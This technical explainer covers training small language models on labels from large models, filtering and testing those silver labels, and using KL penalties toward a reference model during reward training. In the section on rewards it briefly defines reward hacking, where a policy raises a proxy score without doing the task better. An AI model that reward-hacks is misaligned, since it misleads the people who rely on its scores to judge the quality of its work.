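# Training small language models on large-model labels, and anchoring later reward training to a reference model with a KL penalty

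## What are silver labels, and what is a reference model?

A silver label is a label or answer that a model produces and a developer uses for training without a person checking it first. A reference model is a frozen copy of a model that developers keep to measure how far later training has moved the original. Both are used in a common way of building small language models. A much larger model writes the training data, the small model learns to reproduce it, and a second round of training rewards the small model for outputs that score well. During that second round, a penalty on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence can keep the small model close to the reference model.

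A company might want a short summary of every support ticket it receives. The largest models do this well, but using them means paying for every call and sending customers' words to another firm's servers. A model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) is cheap to run in-house, but it summarizes badly unless it is trained for the job. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) tests fine-tuning on customer-support tasks, including conversation summaries, using models with 0.6 to 2 billion parameters from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family. On the study's internal suite of tasks, fine-tuning raised the smallest Qwen model's score from 19.6 to 59.3 and the largest one's from 34.8 to 67.0.

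### Next tokens, target answers and rewards

A language model computes a probability distribution over the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Suppose a model is summarizing a support ticket in which a customer says the company charged her card twice in March and nobody has replied to her emails. After the opening words "Customer was charged", the model might assign a probability of 0.8 to "twice", 0.05 to "late", and the rest to the thousands of other tokens in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again until the summary is complete. The probability of a summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the ticket and the tokens before it.

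Pretraining fits these probabilities to an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on pairs the developer has chosen, here a ticket and a target summary. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the tokens of a three-token target, the whole target has probability 0.36 and the training loss is −ln 0.36, about 1.02. Each update adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which makes the target more probable.

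Reward training is a form of reinforcement learning and needs no target. The model, called the policy, generates its own summaries, each summary is scored, and the update makes high-scoring summaries more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The score can come from a reward model (a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer), a large model acting as judge, or an exact check, which gives a verifiable reward. For example, a program can verify that the order number in the summary matches the one in the ticket, but a summary with the right order number and the wrong complaint would still pass. Because scores like these can be high even when the summary is bad, they are proxy rewards. A policy that raises its proxy reward without getting better at the real task is reward hacking.

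In most reinforcement learning, the policy starts from random parameters, so it has no abilities to lose. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a language model starts reward training with many abilities already in place, so the optimisation must be kept from drifting too far. In this literature, drift means any change in a model's output distribution away from an earlier version, whether wanted or not.

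### Gold labels and silver labels

Gold labels come from qualified people or from an exact check. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends written guidelines and, ideally, domain experts. It also recommends keeping the gold set strictly separate from prompts, fine-tuning and training data, because any leak inflates the measured agreement. At the ticket company, two experienced support agents might spend several days writing and cross-checking summaries for 300 tickets, so doing the same for 50,000 would be impractical.

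The company sends each of the 50,000 tickets to a large model with instructions and stores the output. The large model is called the teacher, the 1-billion-parameter model is the student, and training the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs is called distillation. Lambert's *Lecture 7* distinguishes two meanings of "distillation". In the technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's full probability distribution over tokens. In the colloquial sense, which is now more common, a weaker model trains on text from a stronger one. This second kind needs only the teacher's text, so it also works with commercial models whose owners don't expose the probabilities.

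The quality of silver labels depends heavily on the task. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) examines which language models scientists use across 21 million articles, which required deciding whether each passage described using a model or only mentioned one. Human annotators labelled 150 gold passages, and the teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached an F1 of 0.94 against them. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive labels that are right with the share of true cases found. DeepSeek then labelled 1,500 passages to train SciBERT, a small model for scientific text, which scored 0.93 in cross-validation. If the folds came from the silver passages, as the description implies, that score measures agreement with DeepSeek more than it measures correctness, but the difference is probably small because DeepSeek agreed so closely with the gold labels.

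The labels were much worse for medical triage. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), two researchers reviewed 300 labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and changed 114 (38%). Agreement between the model and the final labels was 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement may come from hard cases on which two clinicians would also differ, because the figure doesn't measure how well people agree with each other. Still, a student model trained on such labels would learn from many that the reviewers rejected.

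A developer who tests the student only on more silver labels will not notice the errors it learned from the teacher. In *Auto-Features*, a November 2026 paper on recognising equipment in car adverts, a Qwen model learned from labels by Google's Gemini. The same checkpoint scored an F1 of 68.4% on adverts with Gemini's labels and 55.2% on 210 adverts with human ("gold") labels. Part of the gap came from mistakes in the gold labels, which an audit found to be behind about a third of the disagreements between them and the student. The rest of the gap is a reason to pay for a gold test set even when every training label is silver.

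### The usual sequence

For the ticket model, the whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Support agents write the gold summaries, and the company locks them away for testing.
2. The teacher summarises the large pool of tickets. Engineers compare a sample of its output with what the agents would have written, rework the instructions and throw out malformed answers.
3. The student goes through SFT on the silver summaries. The saved result is the SFT checkpoint, and because it gives reward training a competent model to begin from, people also speak of a warm start.
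4. Engineers make two copies of the checkpoint. One stays frozen as the reference model. The other becomes the policy.
5. Reward training updates the policy only. If the recipe includes a KL penalty, the reference model also computes a probability for each summary that the policy generates, and the policy loses reward as the two models' distributions move apart.

Many projects stop after step 3. Dunivin's did, since a classifier used only for counting has little need for a second stage. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open recipe for chat models that continues through the later stages. It starts with SFT on about 1 million mostly synthetic examples, drawn from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, then trains on about 1 million pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finishes with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. Its first stage is about a hundred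 times larger than that of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose three-stage recipe became the early standard, which started from roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people.

The KL penalty in step 5 is optional. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, presents it as the typical choice when the reward comes from a learned model, because a policy that maximises such a reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. According to the textbook, the reference model is often the SFT model. A coefficient, β, sets the penalty's strength. Many developers now omit the penalty when rewards are verifiable. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert names GLM-5, whose developers removed it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3, whose recipes have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

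When the penalty is used, it links the two stages by discouraging the policy from departing from what the reference model learned from the silver summaries. If the teacher tended to leave out the customer's deadline, the student probably picked up that habit in step 3. The penalty in step 5 then discourages the policy from losing the habit, just as it discourages it from losing good grammar, because the calculation doesn't distinguish between the two.

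### KL divergence and its two directions

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes, the standard formula, as in the RLHF Book's *Definitions* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), is

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

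Suppose that after "Customer wants a" only two tokens are possible, "refund" and "replacement". One model gives them the probabilities P = (0.9, 0.1) and another gives Q = (0.5, 0.5). Then

KL(P||Q) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats,

KL(Q||P) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51 nats.

The order matters because the first distribution supplies the weights. In the second line, half the weight falls on "replacement", where Q is five times as large as P, and that term alone is larger than the first line's total. Because swapping the distributions can change the result, KL is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one.

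KL(P||Q) is the average of ln P(x) − ln Q(x) over outcomes drawn from P, so we can estimate it by sampling from P and computing both probabilities for each sample. We don't have to sum over every possible summary, which would be impractical because there are far too many. The log-ratio for a complete summary is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens.

Which direction is "forward" depends on which of the two distributions is in training. Call the fixed one the target.

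| | Formula | Samples come from | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | KL(target \|\| model) | the target | SFT on a teacher's answers |
| Reverse KL | KL(model \|\| target) | the model in training | the KL penalty, with the reference model as target |

If P is the target and Q is the model, the forward KL in the example is 0.37 nats and the reverse KL is 0.51. Lambert shows that SFT minimises the forward KL, because its loss equals the forward KL from the data distribution to the model plus the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. The penalty uses the reverse KL, with samples drawn from the policy and the reference model as the target. If the teacher replaces the reference model as the target, the result is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies token probabilities for them.

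Forward and reverse KL penalise different mistakes most heavily. If a teacher begins half its summaries with "Customer" and half with "User", and the student always begins with "Customer", the forward KL on that first token is infinite, because the student gives "User" zero probability. The reverse KL is only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, because the teacher gives "Customer" a probability of one half. Forward KL therefore pushes a model to cover all of the target's behaviour ("mass-covering"), while reverse KL allows it to settle on a part ("mode-seeking").

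### Historical origins

Silver labels are older than large language models. *Assessment of NER solutions against the first and second CALBC Silver Standard* (Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2011) describes a corpus of 100,000 biomedical abstracts with 1,121,705 automatic annotations of genes, chemicals, diseases and species. Four project partners ran their own annotation systems over the text, and the corpus includes only annotations that at least two systems agreed on. That standard is stricter than today's, since "silver" now often means the output of a single model. Distillation developed separately, as a way to compress networks. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained one speech model on the averaged probabilities of ten models, and credited Rich Caruana's group with the original idea. A conventionally trained model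 classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, compared with 61.1% for the ten models together and 60.8% for the distilled model. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, trained a smaller "student" model on a larger "teacher" model's finished text instead of its probabilities, a method that is the direct ancestor of training on a large model's answers. Their teacher, an English-German translation network with 221 million parameters, scored 19.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. An 84-million-parameter student scored 17.6 when trained on human translations and 19.0 when trained on the teacher's. Further training on the teacher's candidate translations that were closest to the human ones raised the student's score to 19.3.

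KL control is a term from control theory for problems in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to some prior way of behaving. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to networks that generate melodies and molecules. For melodies, they pretrained a network on existing tunes, froze a copy, and rewarded a second copy for following rules of music theory, with a penalty for diverging from the frozen one. The rules only partly defined good music, and the frozen network supplied what they missed. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, using rewards learned from human judgements. With 5,000 comparisons by paid labellers, they trained it to continue passages in a chosen style, and people preferred the result to the starting model's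 text 86% of the time. Looser penalties led to higher reward but less natural prose. These style experiments already used a frozen SFT checkpoint as the reference, GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning on a collection of books, but its training text was ordinary human writing rather than labels from a teacher model.

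## How does a large model's output become training data for a small one?

The procedure begins by setting aside a test set, which the large model, or teacher, must never label. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small models to sort harmful prompts into seven categories. The training labels came from Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. They kept 6,361 gold rows out of this labelling.

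A test set also needs cases on which the student might fail. The safety benchmarks that supplied most of the gold rows contain only harmful prompts, so a model that blocked everything would have raised no false alarms on them. Cruz Filho and colleagues therefore added 600 harmless prompts, many worded to look dangerous. They also deleted the training copy of any prompt they found in both the training and the test data. A weakness of their gold labels is that they come from translating each benchmark's own categories into the seven new ones, and nobody has compared the result with human judgement.

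### Choosing a teacher

Developers can use gold labels to compare candidate teachers before paying for a large labelling run. In *A Scalable Pipeline for LLM-Teacher Distillation Labeling*, Yenugula (2026) had flan-t5-base, a small instruction-tuned model, relabel two public datasets with gold labels. The model agreed with the gold label on 94.7% of sentiment items, at a computing cost of $0.0022 per 1,000 items. When it classified tweets as ironic or not, agreement was 49.6%, about what random guessing would give. The F1 averaged over the two classes was 0.331, the score a model would get by giving every tweet the same label.

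Yenugula did not train a student model, but one would have learned almost nothing from those irony labels. A current large model would presumably label irony much better. Still, the good result on sentiment did not predict the failure on irony, so the comparison is worth repeating for every new task.

A larger model is not always a better teacher. In *DistilledGemma*, Aboelwafa, Samir and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on whether they could tell if a historical newspaper article places a person at a location. The largest, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, had the highest macro recall (the share of true cases found, averaged over the labels), at 0.7255. But Qwen3-4B scored 0.6463, higher than the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 at 0.6063.

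*OpenThoughts* (2025) compares teachers by how well their students perform. Students trained on science questions averaged 39.1 on reasoning benchmarks when QwQ-32B was the teacher and 35.9 when it was the much larger DeepSeek-R1. If the budget allows, training a trial student on a few thousand labels from each candidate tests the teachers more directly than measuring their own accuracy. It is also better to choose the teacher on one part of the gold set and report final scores on another, because the winner usually scores a little higher on the rows used to choose it than it would on new ones.

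### Instructions, inputs and sampling

The labelling prompt in Aboelwafa and colleagues' study defines two relations between a person and a place. "At" means the person has been there, and "isAt" means the person is there at the time of the article. If an article reports that Napoleon reached Vienna yesterday after years in Paris, "at" is true for both cities but "isAt" is true only for Vienna. The prompt adds that "isAt" cannot be true when "at" is false. It also rules out outside knowledge, makes FALSE the default when evidence is missing, and requires a short explanation before each label, where it can still affect the label.

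Small changes in the instructions can change the labels. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) reports that removing the definitions of the assay classes from the prompt flipped a number of labels, some towards the reference labels. Longer instructions are therefore not automatically better, and it makes sense to try several versions on gold examples.

Sometimes the inputs have to be synthetic too. *Fine-Tuning Small Language Models as Efficient Enterprise Search Relevance Labelers* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to grade how well a company document answers an employee's search query. Real queries are often confidential, so GPT-4o wrote queries from 1,500 internal documents. A keyword search then fetched four other documents for each query, and GPT-4o graded each query-document pair from 0 to 4. This gave a roughly even spread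 of grades, including many near misses. An earlier attempt, in which a small model wrote queries to match a requested grade, had failed because the model tended to write relevant queries even when asked for irrelevant ones. Only 60.8% of its output matched the requested class.

The developer must also choose a sampling temperature, which controls how often the teacher's less probable tokens appear. Aboelwafa and colleagues used temperature 0, at which the software always takes the most probable token. *Context-CoT* (2026) uses 0.7 and collects one answer from each of six teachers, so a later filter has several answers to choose from. Labelling can be quick. Cruz Filho and colleagues made one call per prompt and labelled about 97,000 prompts in 7.9 hours on a single graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

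### Labels, reasoning, answers and probabilities

A teacher can supply four kinds of training data. For a support ticket they might look like this:

| Teacher's output | Example | What the student can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare label | "billing" | The decision |
| Label with reasoning | "The card was charged twice in March, so this is billing" | The decision and the steps towards it |
| Full answer | A two-sentence summary of the ticket | Content, wording and length |
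| Token probabilities | "billing" 0.7, "refund" 0.2, "account" 0.1 | The decision and how close the alternatives were |

Training on a teacher's reasoning helps a student with tasks that require calculation. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares students trained on a teacher's full reasoning with students trained only on its final answers. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model solved 30.1% of the problems when trained on the reasoning and 4.2% when trained only on answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 74.9% and 6.1%, respectively. The drop is probably so large because a student trained only on answers also learns to answer without working through the problem.

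Explanations can hinder a student that only needs to make quick judgements. Kang and colleagues removed them from their relevance labels because the explanations made the training signal inconsistent and the student's output too long. Aboelwafa and colleagues kept theirs because they believed explanations help a student generalise, but they did not train a second student without them, so their results cannot show whether they do.

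### Why SFT minimises forward KL

SFT treats all text from the teacher in the same way, whether it is one word or a page. For a prompt x and a teacher answer y with tokens y₁, y₂, ..., the loss is

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, ..., yₜ₋₁) = −ln p(y | x),

where p is the student's distribution and the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. Now let q(y | x) be the distribution from which the training answers come. The average loss for this prompt is the cross-entropy of q and p. Lambert splits it by adding and subtracting Σ q ln q:

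average L = −Σ q(y | x) · ln p(y | x)

= −Σ q(y | x) · ln q(y | x) + Σ q(y | x) · ln( q(y | x) / p(y | x) )

= H(q) + KL(q||p).

These sums are over all possible answers, and H(q) is the entropy of the training data. Only the KL term depends on p, so lowering the average loss lowers the forward KL.

Suppose three quarters of the summaries in the data begin with "Customer" and the rest with "User", while the student gives each word a probability of one half. The average loss on the first token is 0.693, of which 0.562 is the entropy of the data and 0.131 is the KL divergence. A student that matched the data perfectly would still have a loss of 0.562.

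The student is trained to match the distribution of the training data, which can differ from the teacher's own. If the developer samples at temperature 0, every summary begins with "Customer" and the entropy of the first word falls to zero. The student then learns to begin every summary that way, although the teacher gives "User" some probability. Kim and Rush's method of training on finished translations similarly replaced the teacher's whole distribution with a single high-probability output.

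### What is lost when only text is available

A hard label is a single token taken from the teacher, and a soft label is the teacher's full distribution over the next token. Given only the hard label "billing", the student cannot tell whether the teacher assigned it a probability of 0.7 or 0.99 without many samples on similar tickets. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* that the average hard-label loss has the same minimum as the forward KL to the teacher. Training on text alone therefore keeps the same target but makes each example less informative, which matters because training data is finite and small students cannot fit everything.

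In the comparisons below, a developer who has only the large model's text, and so must train on hard labels, loses between zero and about seven points relative to soft labels. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was distilled into a 1-billion-parameter one, the smaller model's average benchmark score rose from 14.40 to 23.25 with soft labels and to 16.42 with hard labels. For a Qwen pair with 7 and 3 billion parameters, hard labels did slightly better, 52.45 to 51.87. On mathematics and on code, soft labels scored one to two points higher.

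A fixed mixture of the hard-label and soft-label losses beat either one alone in both the Llama and the Qwen pair, with scores of 24.23 and 53.56. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the student having to continue from its own text. At some points in an answer the next token must be exact, such as a plus sign in a derivation. A soft-label student that gives the minus sign a little probability will sometimes sample it and make the rest of the answer wrong, and hard labels suppress such alternatives. Elsewhere, as in the choice between "excellent" and "great", several tokens are acceptable, and soft labels preserve the variety. Adding hard labels made students match the teacher less closely on the teacher's text and more closely on their own, which fits this explanation.

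Soft labels also have practical limits. Lambert notes that teacher and student need the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because otherwise their probabilities refer to different tokens. The labels can also take up a lot of space. In *Vector-Quantized Soft Label Compression for Dataset Distillation* (2026), those for a small instruction dataset took up about 112 GB, which the paper's method compressed to 200 MB. Keeping only the teacher's top few scores saves space too, but setting the rest to zero creates a false target. For this reason, *Student-Guided Teacher Distillation for Efficient LLM Task Routing* (2026), which trains a 60-category classifier, uses these shortened lists only to pick a hard label and applies the KL term only to items with all 60 scores.

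### Filtering the outputs

A filter removes outputs that look wrong before the student trains on them, which also changes the distribution that SFT fits. If the filter keeps answer y to prompt x with probability a(x, y), the student's target changes from the large model's distribution q(y | x) to q(y | x) · a(x, y), rescaled to sum to 1 over y. Prompts whose answers mostly fail the filter also become rarer in the data.

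The simplest filters use the model's confidence. *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (2026), a system for detecting conspiracy beliefs in text, kept a silver label only if the probability of the positive class was at least 0.99 or at most 0.01. This added 813 items to a training set of 3,643. Here the model labelled data for its own retraining, but the same rule works with any teacher whose probabilities are available.

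If the teacher returns only text, the developer can ask it to state its confidence instead. On one task in the bioassay study, high-confidence labels differed from the reference labels at most 10% of the time, and less confident ones differed more often. The 10% is not an error rate, because the reference labels were themselves silver. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* proposes sending the low-confidence labels to human curators.

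Another approach is to draw several answers to the same prompt and keep those that agree. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) labels emotions in Polish texts by majority vote over three samples from DeepSeek-V3. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) keeps a label only if it appears in at least four of five runs.

Agreement among a model's sampled answers is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 agreed with itself at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Keeping only those cases would have discarded 23% of the data and raised the accuracy of its majority answers from 48% to just 52%. The same threshold helped more with the smaller GPT-4.1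 mini, prompted to reason step by step, where it kept 59% of cases and raised accuracy from 58% to 72%.

These 2025 models were working near the limit of their ability, and agreement is probably more useful on easier tasks. But repeated sampling can only remove errors that vary between samples. Adding a second model family may help less than hoped, because Ding also found, in an exploratory check, that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

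Kang and colleagues repeated the labelling only when GPT-4o gave a grade of 0 or 1 to the document from which it had written the query. They kept the low grade if it recurred and dropped the query if it did not.

When the developer already has the correct answers, a program can discard every output with a wrong final answer, but this doesn't check the reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines synthetic school math problems in which a program can verify every step. The reasoning was invalid for 0.5% of correct answers at a depth of 15 operations and 31.6% at a depth of 23. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem in medicine. On 784 questions that both a base model and its distilled version answered correctly, 37.5% of the distilled model's reasoning steps were wrong, compared with 22.1% of the base model's, excluding steps whose correctness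 the audit could not determine.

Stricter filtering did not produce better students in several experiments. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), students trained only on examples that people had picked out for correct reasoning did 5–11% worse than students trained on every example with a correct answer. The paper's explanation is that stricter selection improves quality but leaves fewer examples. OpenThoughts dropped filtering altogether, and for code, mathematics and science this worked about as well as the best filter, or better.

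*Hint Tuning* (2026) suggests another reason. Keeping only the reasoning traces with correct answers left 421 of about 1,000, and the removed traces were mostly long ones on difficult problems. Models trained on the full set learned to use more computation on harder problems, while those trained on the filtered set largely did not.

These results all concern reasoning. Filtering probably matters more for classification, because a wrong label without reasoning contains nothing correct, while a long derivation with a wrong answer can still contain many correct steps. The developer can measure a filter's value by training one student on filtered data and another on unfiltered data.

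### Testing the student

The last step is to compare the student's score on the gold set with its teacher's and, ideally, with the same small model's score before training. Three studies from 2026 show the range of outcomes.

| | Teacher | Student | Silver data | Teacher's score | Student's score | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz Filho and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 8B | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | About 97,000 labelled prompts | 0.556 (macro-F1) | 0.503 | Not reported |
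| Aboelwafa and colleagues | Gemma 4, 26 billion, first tuned on gold labels | Gemma 4, 2.3 billion | Labels and explanations for 104 articles | 0.7015 (macro recall) | 0.6171 | 0.5329 |
| Kang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Phi-3.5 Mini | 14,000 graded pairs | 0.944 (NDCG) | 0.953 | 0.815 |

The safety study also included a much simpler student, a logistic regression on word and character counts, which scored 0.529 and beat every neural student on this part of the test. The ranking reversed on the 600 harmless prompts, where the simple model raised false alarms on 25.2%, the Qwen student on 3.8% and the teacher on 4.8%. The Qwen student blocked 70.8% of harmful prompts, close to the teacher's 73.6%, and a compressed version of it took about 128 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor.

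Cruz Filho and colleagues gave rare categories more weight in the loss because two thirds of the silver labels were "safe". This weighting was the only training choice they tested that clearly mattered. Without it, macro-F1 fell by 0.171 on a small test network.

Aboelwafa and colleagues trained a student model one eleventh the size of its teacher that reached about 88% of the teacher's score. They already had gold labels for the student's training data, because they had used the same labels to tune the teacher. They did not report results for a student of the same size trained directly on the gold labels, so it is unclear how much using the teacher's labels instead helped.

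The search study tested its student on 923 query-document pairs graded by trained annotators. NDCG measures how well a ranking puts the most relevant documents first, with 1 as the best score. The student scored only 0.009 higher than GPT-4o, and the statistical test supports only the claim that it was not meaningfully worse. Using more labels did not improve the student, which scored 0.954 with 24,000 graded pairs. Better inputs helped, since the score fell to 0.943 without a step in which GPT-4o rewrote its queries for variety. The student costs about a nineteenth as much per token as GPT-4o.

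*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) studies training on labels collected with a small budget. It used 5 million tokens, with output tokens counted double, to collect labels from an inexpensive teacher model, GLM 5.3 Flash. This produced 12,765 labels for extracting product attributes, 9,412 for judging search results and 6,567 for detecting AI-written documents. At the model's September 2026 prices, each set cost roughly a dollar. The full workloads held between 2.6 and 5.6 million items, so the teacher labelled less than half a percent of each. Two student models, with 360 and 600 million parameters, then trained on the labels with standard settings and processed the rest.

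For comparison, Sonthalia and colleagues gave ten language models the same token budget to build their own solutions as autonomous agents. In 31 of 60 runs, the agent's solution scored below the better of the two students. Some agents used all their tokens without delivering a solution. In both of its runs on product attributes, Claude Sonnet 5 used a small model without training it. These solutions reached F1 scores of 0.194 and 0.113, far below the 0.444 Claude Sonnet 5 scored when answering directly. The best agents did much better, so the result is better evidence that a plain labelling script is a strong baseline than that agents are limited.

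### Licences and providers' terms

A developer needs permission to use both the input texts and the teacher's outputs. For the inputs, Cruz Filho and colleagues sorted their training data by licence: 75,112 prompts came from sources that allow commercial use, and 22,332 from sources with non-commercial or copyleft terms. Only the first group may go into a model meant for deployment. Leaving out the second group made little difference to performance. In a single run with a small network, adding it raised macro-F1 by 0.005 and false alarms by 2.7 percentage points. The developer also has to check, for each teacher, whether its licence or its provider's terms permit training another model on its outputs. Providers can also make distillation harder by technical means. Lambert notes that closed services stopped returning their models' reasoning, which pushed developers towards open models. *Protecting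 Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* tests a subtler defence, in which the provider rewrites the reasoning before releasing it. A 1-billion-parameter Llama student reached 30.1% on GSM8K when trained on the original reasoning, but only 5.9% when trained on the rewritten version.

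## Can a student be more accurate than the labels it was trained on?

A student can be more accurate than its labels if the teacher's mistakes are scattered and the student has enough data. If the teacher makes the same mistake on every text of a certain kind, the student learns that mistake too. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* distinguishes random error, which comes from ambiguous texts or sampling and has no consistent direction, from systematic error, such as always misclassifying one topic.

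### A worked example

Suppose a teacher labels 100,000 product reviews as positive or negative. Half are really positive, and the teacher gets 10% of the labels wrong.

If the labeling errors are random, about 90% of the reviews that resemble a positive review still carry the label "positive". SFT fits the student to that distribution, so with enough data the student gives "positive" a probability of about 0.9. Taking the most probable label then gives the right answer, and the student scores close to 100% against gold labels. Sampling labels from the student's probabilities would bring back the 10% error rate.

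Suppose sarcastic reviews make up 10% of the total, and the teacher labels them all by their literal meaning but labels everything else correctly. Every review like "Great, another charger that died in a week" then has the wrong label, so the student learns to give that label a probability near 1. Its accuracy is about 90%, and more data from the same teacher makes it more confident in the wrong labels but no more accurate.

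A student can be more or less accurate than its labels, depending on whether the teacher's most common label for each kind of text is correct. For example, if 10% of the reviews were sarcastic and the teacher misread 40% of those, a student that couldn't tell the misread ones from the rest would still get every sarcastic review right. If the teacher misread 60% of them, only 6% of all labels would be wrong, but the student would get every sarcastic review wrong and have an error rate of 10%.

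Random errors do less harm when there are more classes. If there are twelve topics and each error is equally likely to be any of the other eleven, the correct topic stays the most common label until the error rate passes 11/12, or about 92%. If all the errors for a topic are the same wrong topic, the limit is 50%. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) derives a stricter condition for a trained student: the correct label must lead each wrong one by a margin. This margin is no longer required if the student trains on the teacher's two most probable labels instead of one.

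### Random errors with limited data

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how label errors affect a model trained on limited data. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had labelled their 2,818 training messages for tasks such as routing support tickets. They replaced some of these labels with wrong ones, trained a 395-million-parameter model on the messages, and scored it on 1,065 other messages whose labels they did not change. In some runs, they picked the wrong label at random from the other options. In another, they always used the option most easily confused with the right one, so "login" became "password".

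| Errors added | Training labels left unaltered | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86.9% |
| 10%, random | 90.7% | 86.7% |
| 20%, random | 80.6% | 83.5% |
| 40%, random | 60.9% | 78.1% |
| 20%, confusable | 80.6% | 79.4% |

With 40% random errors, the student was far more accurate than its labels. Earlier training helped somewhat, since the student scored 69.4% before seeing any of these messages. With confusable errors, it was slightly less accurate than its labels, although the correct label still outnumbered the wrong one by about four to one. By the reasoning above, a student with unlimited data would have overcome these errors, but this one had only about 78 messages per answer option.

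Label errors also lower accuracy more when data is scarce. With half the messages, 20% random errors lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, compared with 3.4 on the full set. Khan and Misri estimate that the full set with 20% random errors was as useful for training as about 1,100 clean messages, and that with confusable errors it was as useful as about 455. These estimates are rough because each noisy result comes from a single run.

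When real teachers make errors, they probably pick the confusable option more often than chance would predict. A model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In the 33 disagreements that involved a choice among named options, it picked the confusable option 11 to 16 times, compared with about nine expected by chance. The count depends on how Khan and Misri identified the confusable option.

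### Why a silver test set misleads

If the test labels come from the same teacher, the product-review example gives these scores:

| Teacher's errors | Student | Score on gold labels | Score on silver labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | Always right | 100% | 90% |
| All sarcastic reviews | Always right | 100% | 90% |
| All sarcastic reviews | Copies every error | 90% | 100% |

Random errors in the test set shrink the differences between students but don't change their order. If a student's true accuracy is a and the labels have an independent error rate e, its expected silver score on a two-class task is

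a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e,

because the student also gets credit when it and the label are both wrong. With e = 0.1, students with true accuracies of 95% and 85% score 86% and 78%. Systematic errors can reverse the order, as the last two rows of the table show.

Classifiers sometimes rank in the same order on silver labels as on gold labels. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) compares classifiers trained on real notes, synthetic notes and notes from a simpler generation method. One of the paper's authors labelled 250 of the test notes by hand. Against these gold labels, the classifiers had macro-F1 scores of 0.598, 0.502 and 0.388 respectively, the same order as on silver labels. The classifier trained on synthetic notes achieved 84% of the score of the one trained on real notes, compared with 83% on silver labels.

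A gold set of clear cases can also make labels look more accurate than they are. In the medical triage study, reviewers changed 38% of Claude's test labels, but only 15% of its labels on 40 inquiries that the researchers had picked because Claude was confident about them. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* also gives figures that point to a systematic error. Claude marked 27.4% of the 700 training inquiries as needing urgent review and 29.0% as suitable for self-care. In the gold set, after human review, those shares were 12.3% and 48.0%. If the two sets are similar samples, Claude's labels were too cautious, and a student trained on them would learn the same caution. BioBERT, a small biomedical model trained on those labels, reached a macro-F1 of only 0.378 on the gold set.

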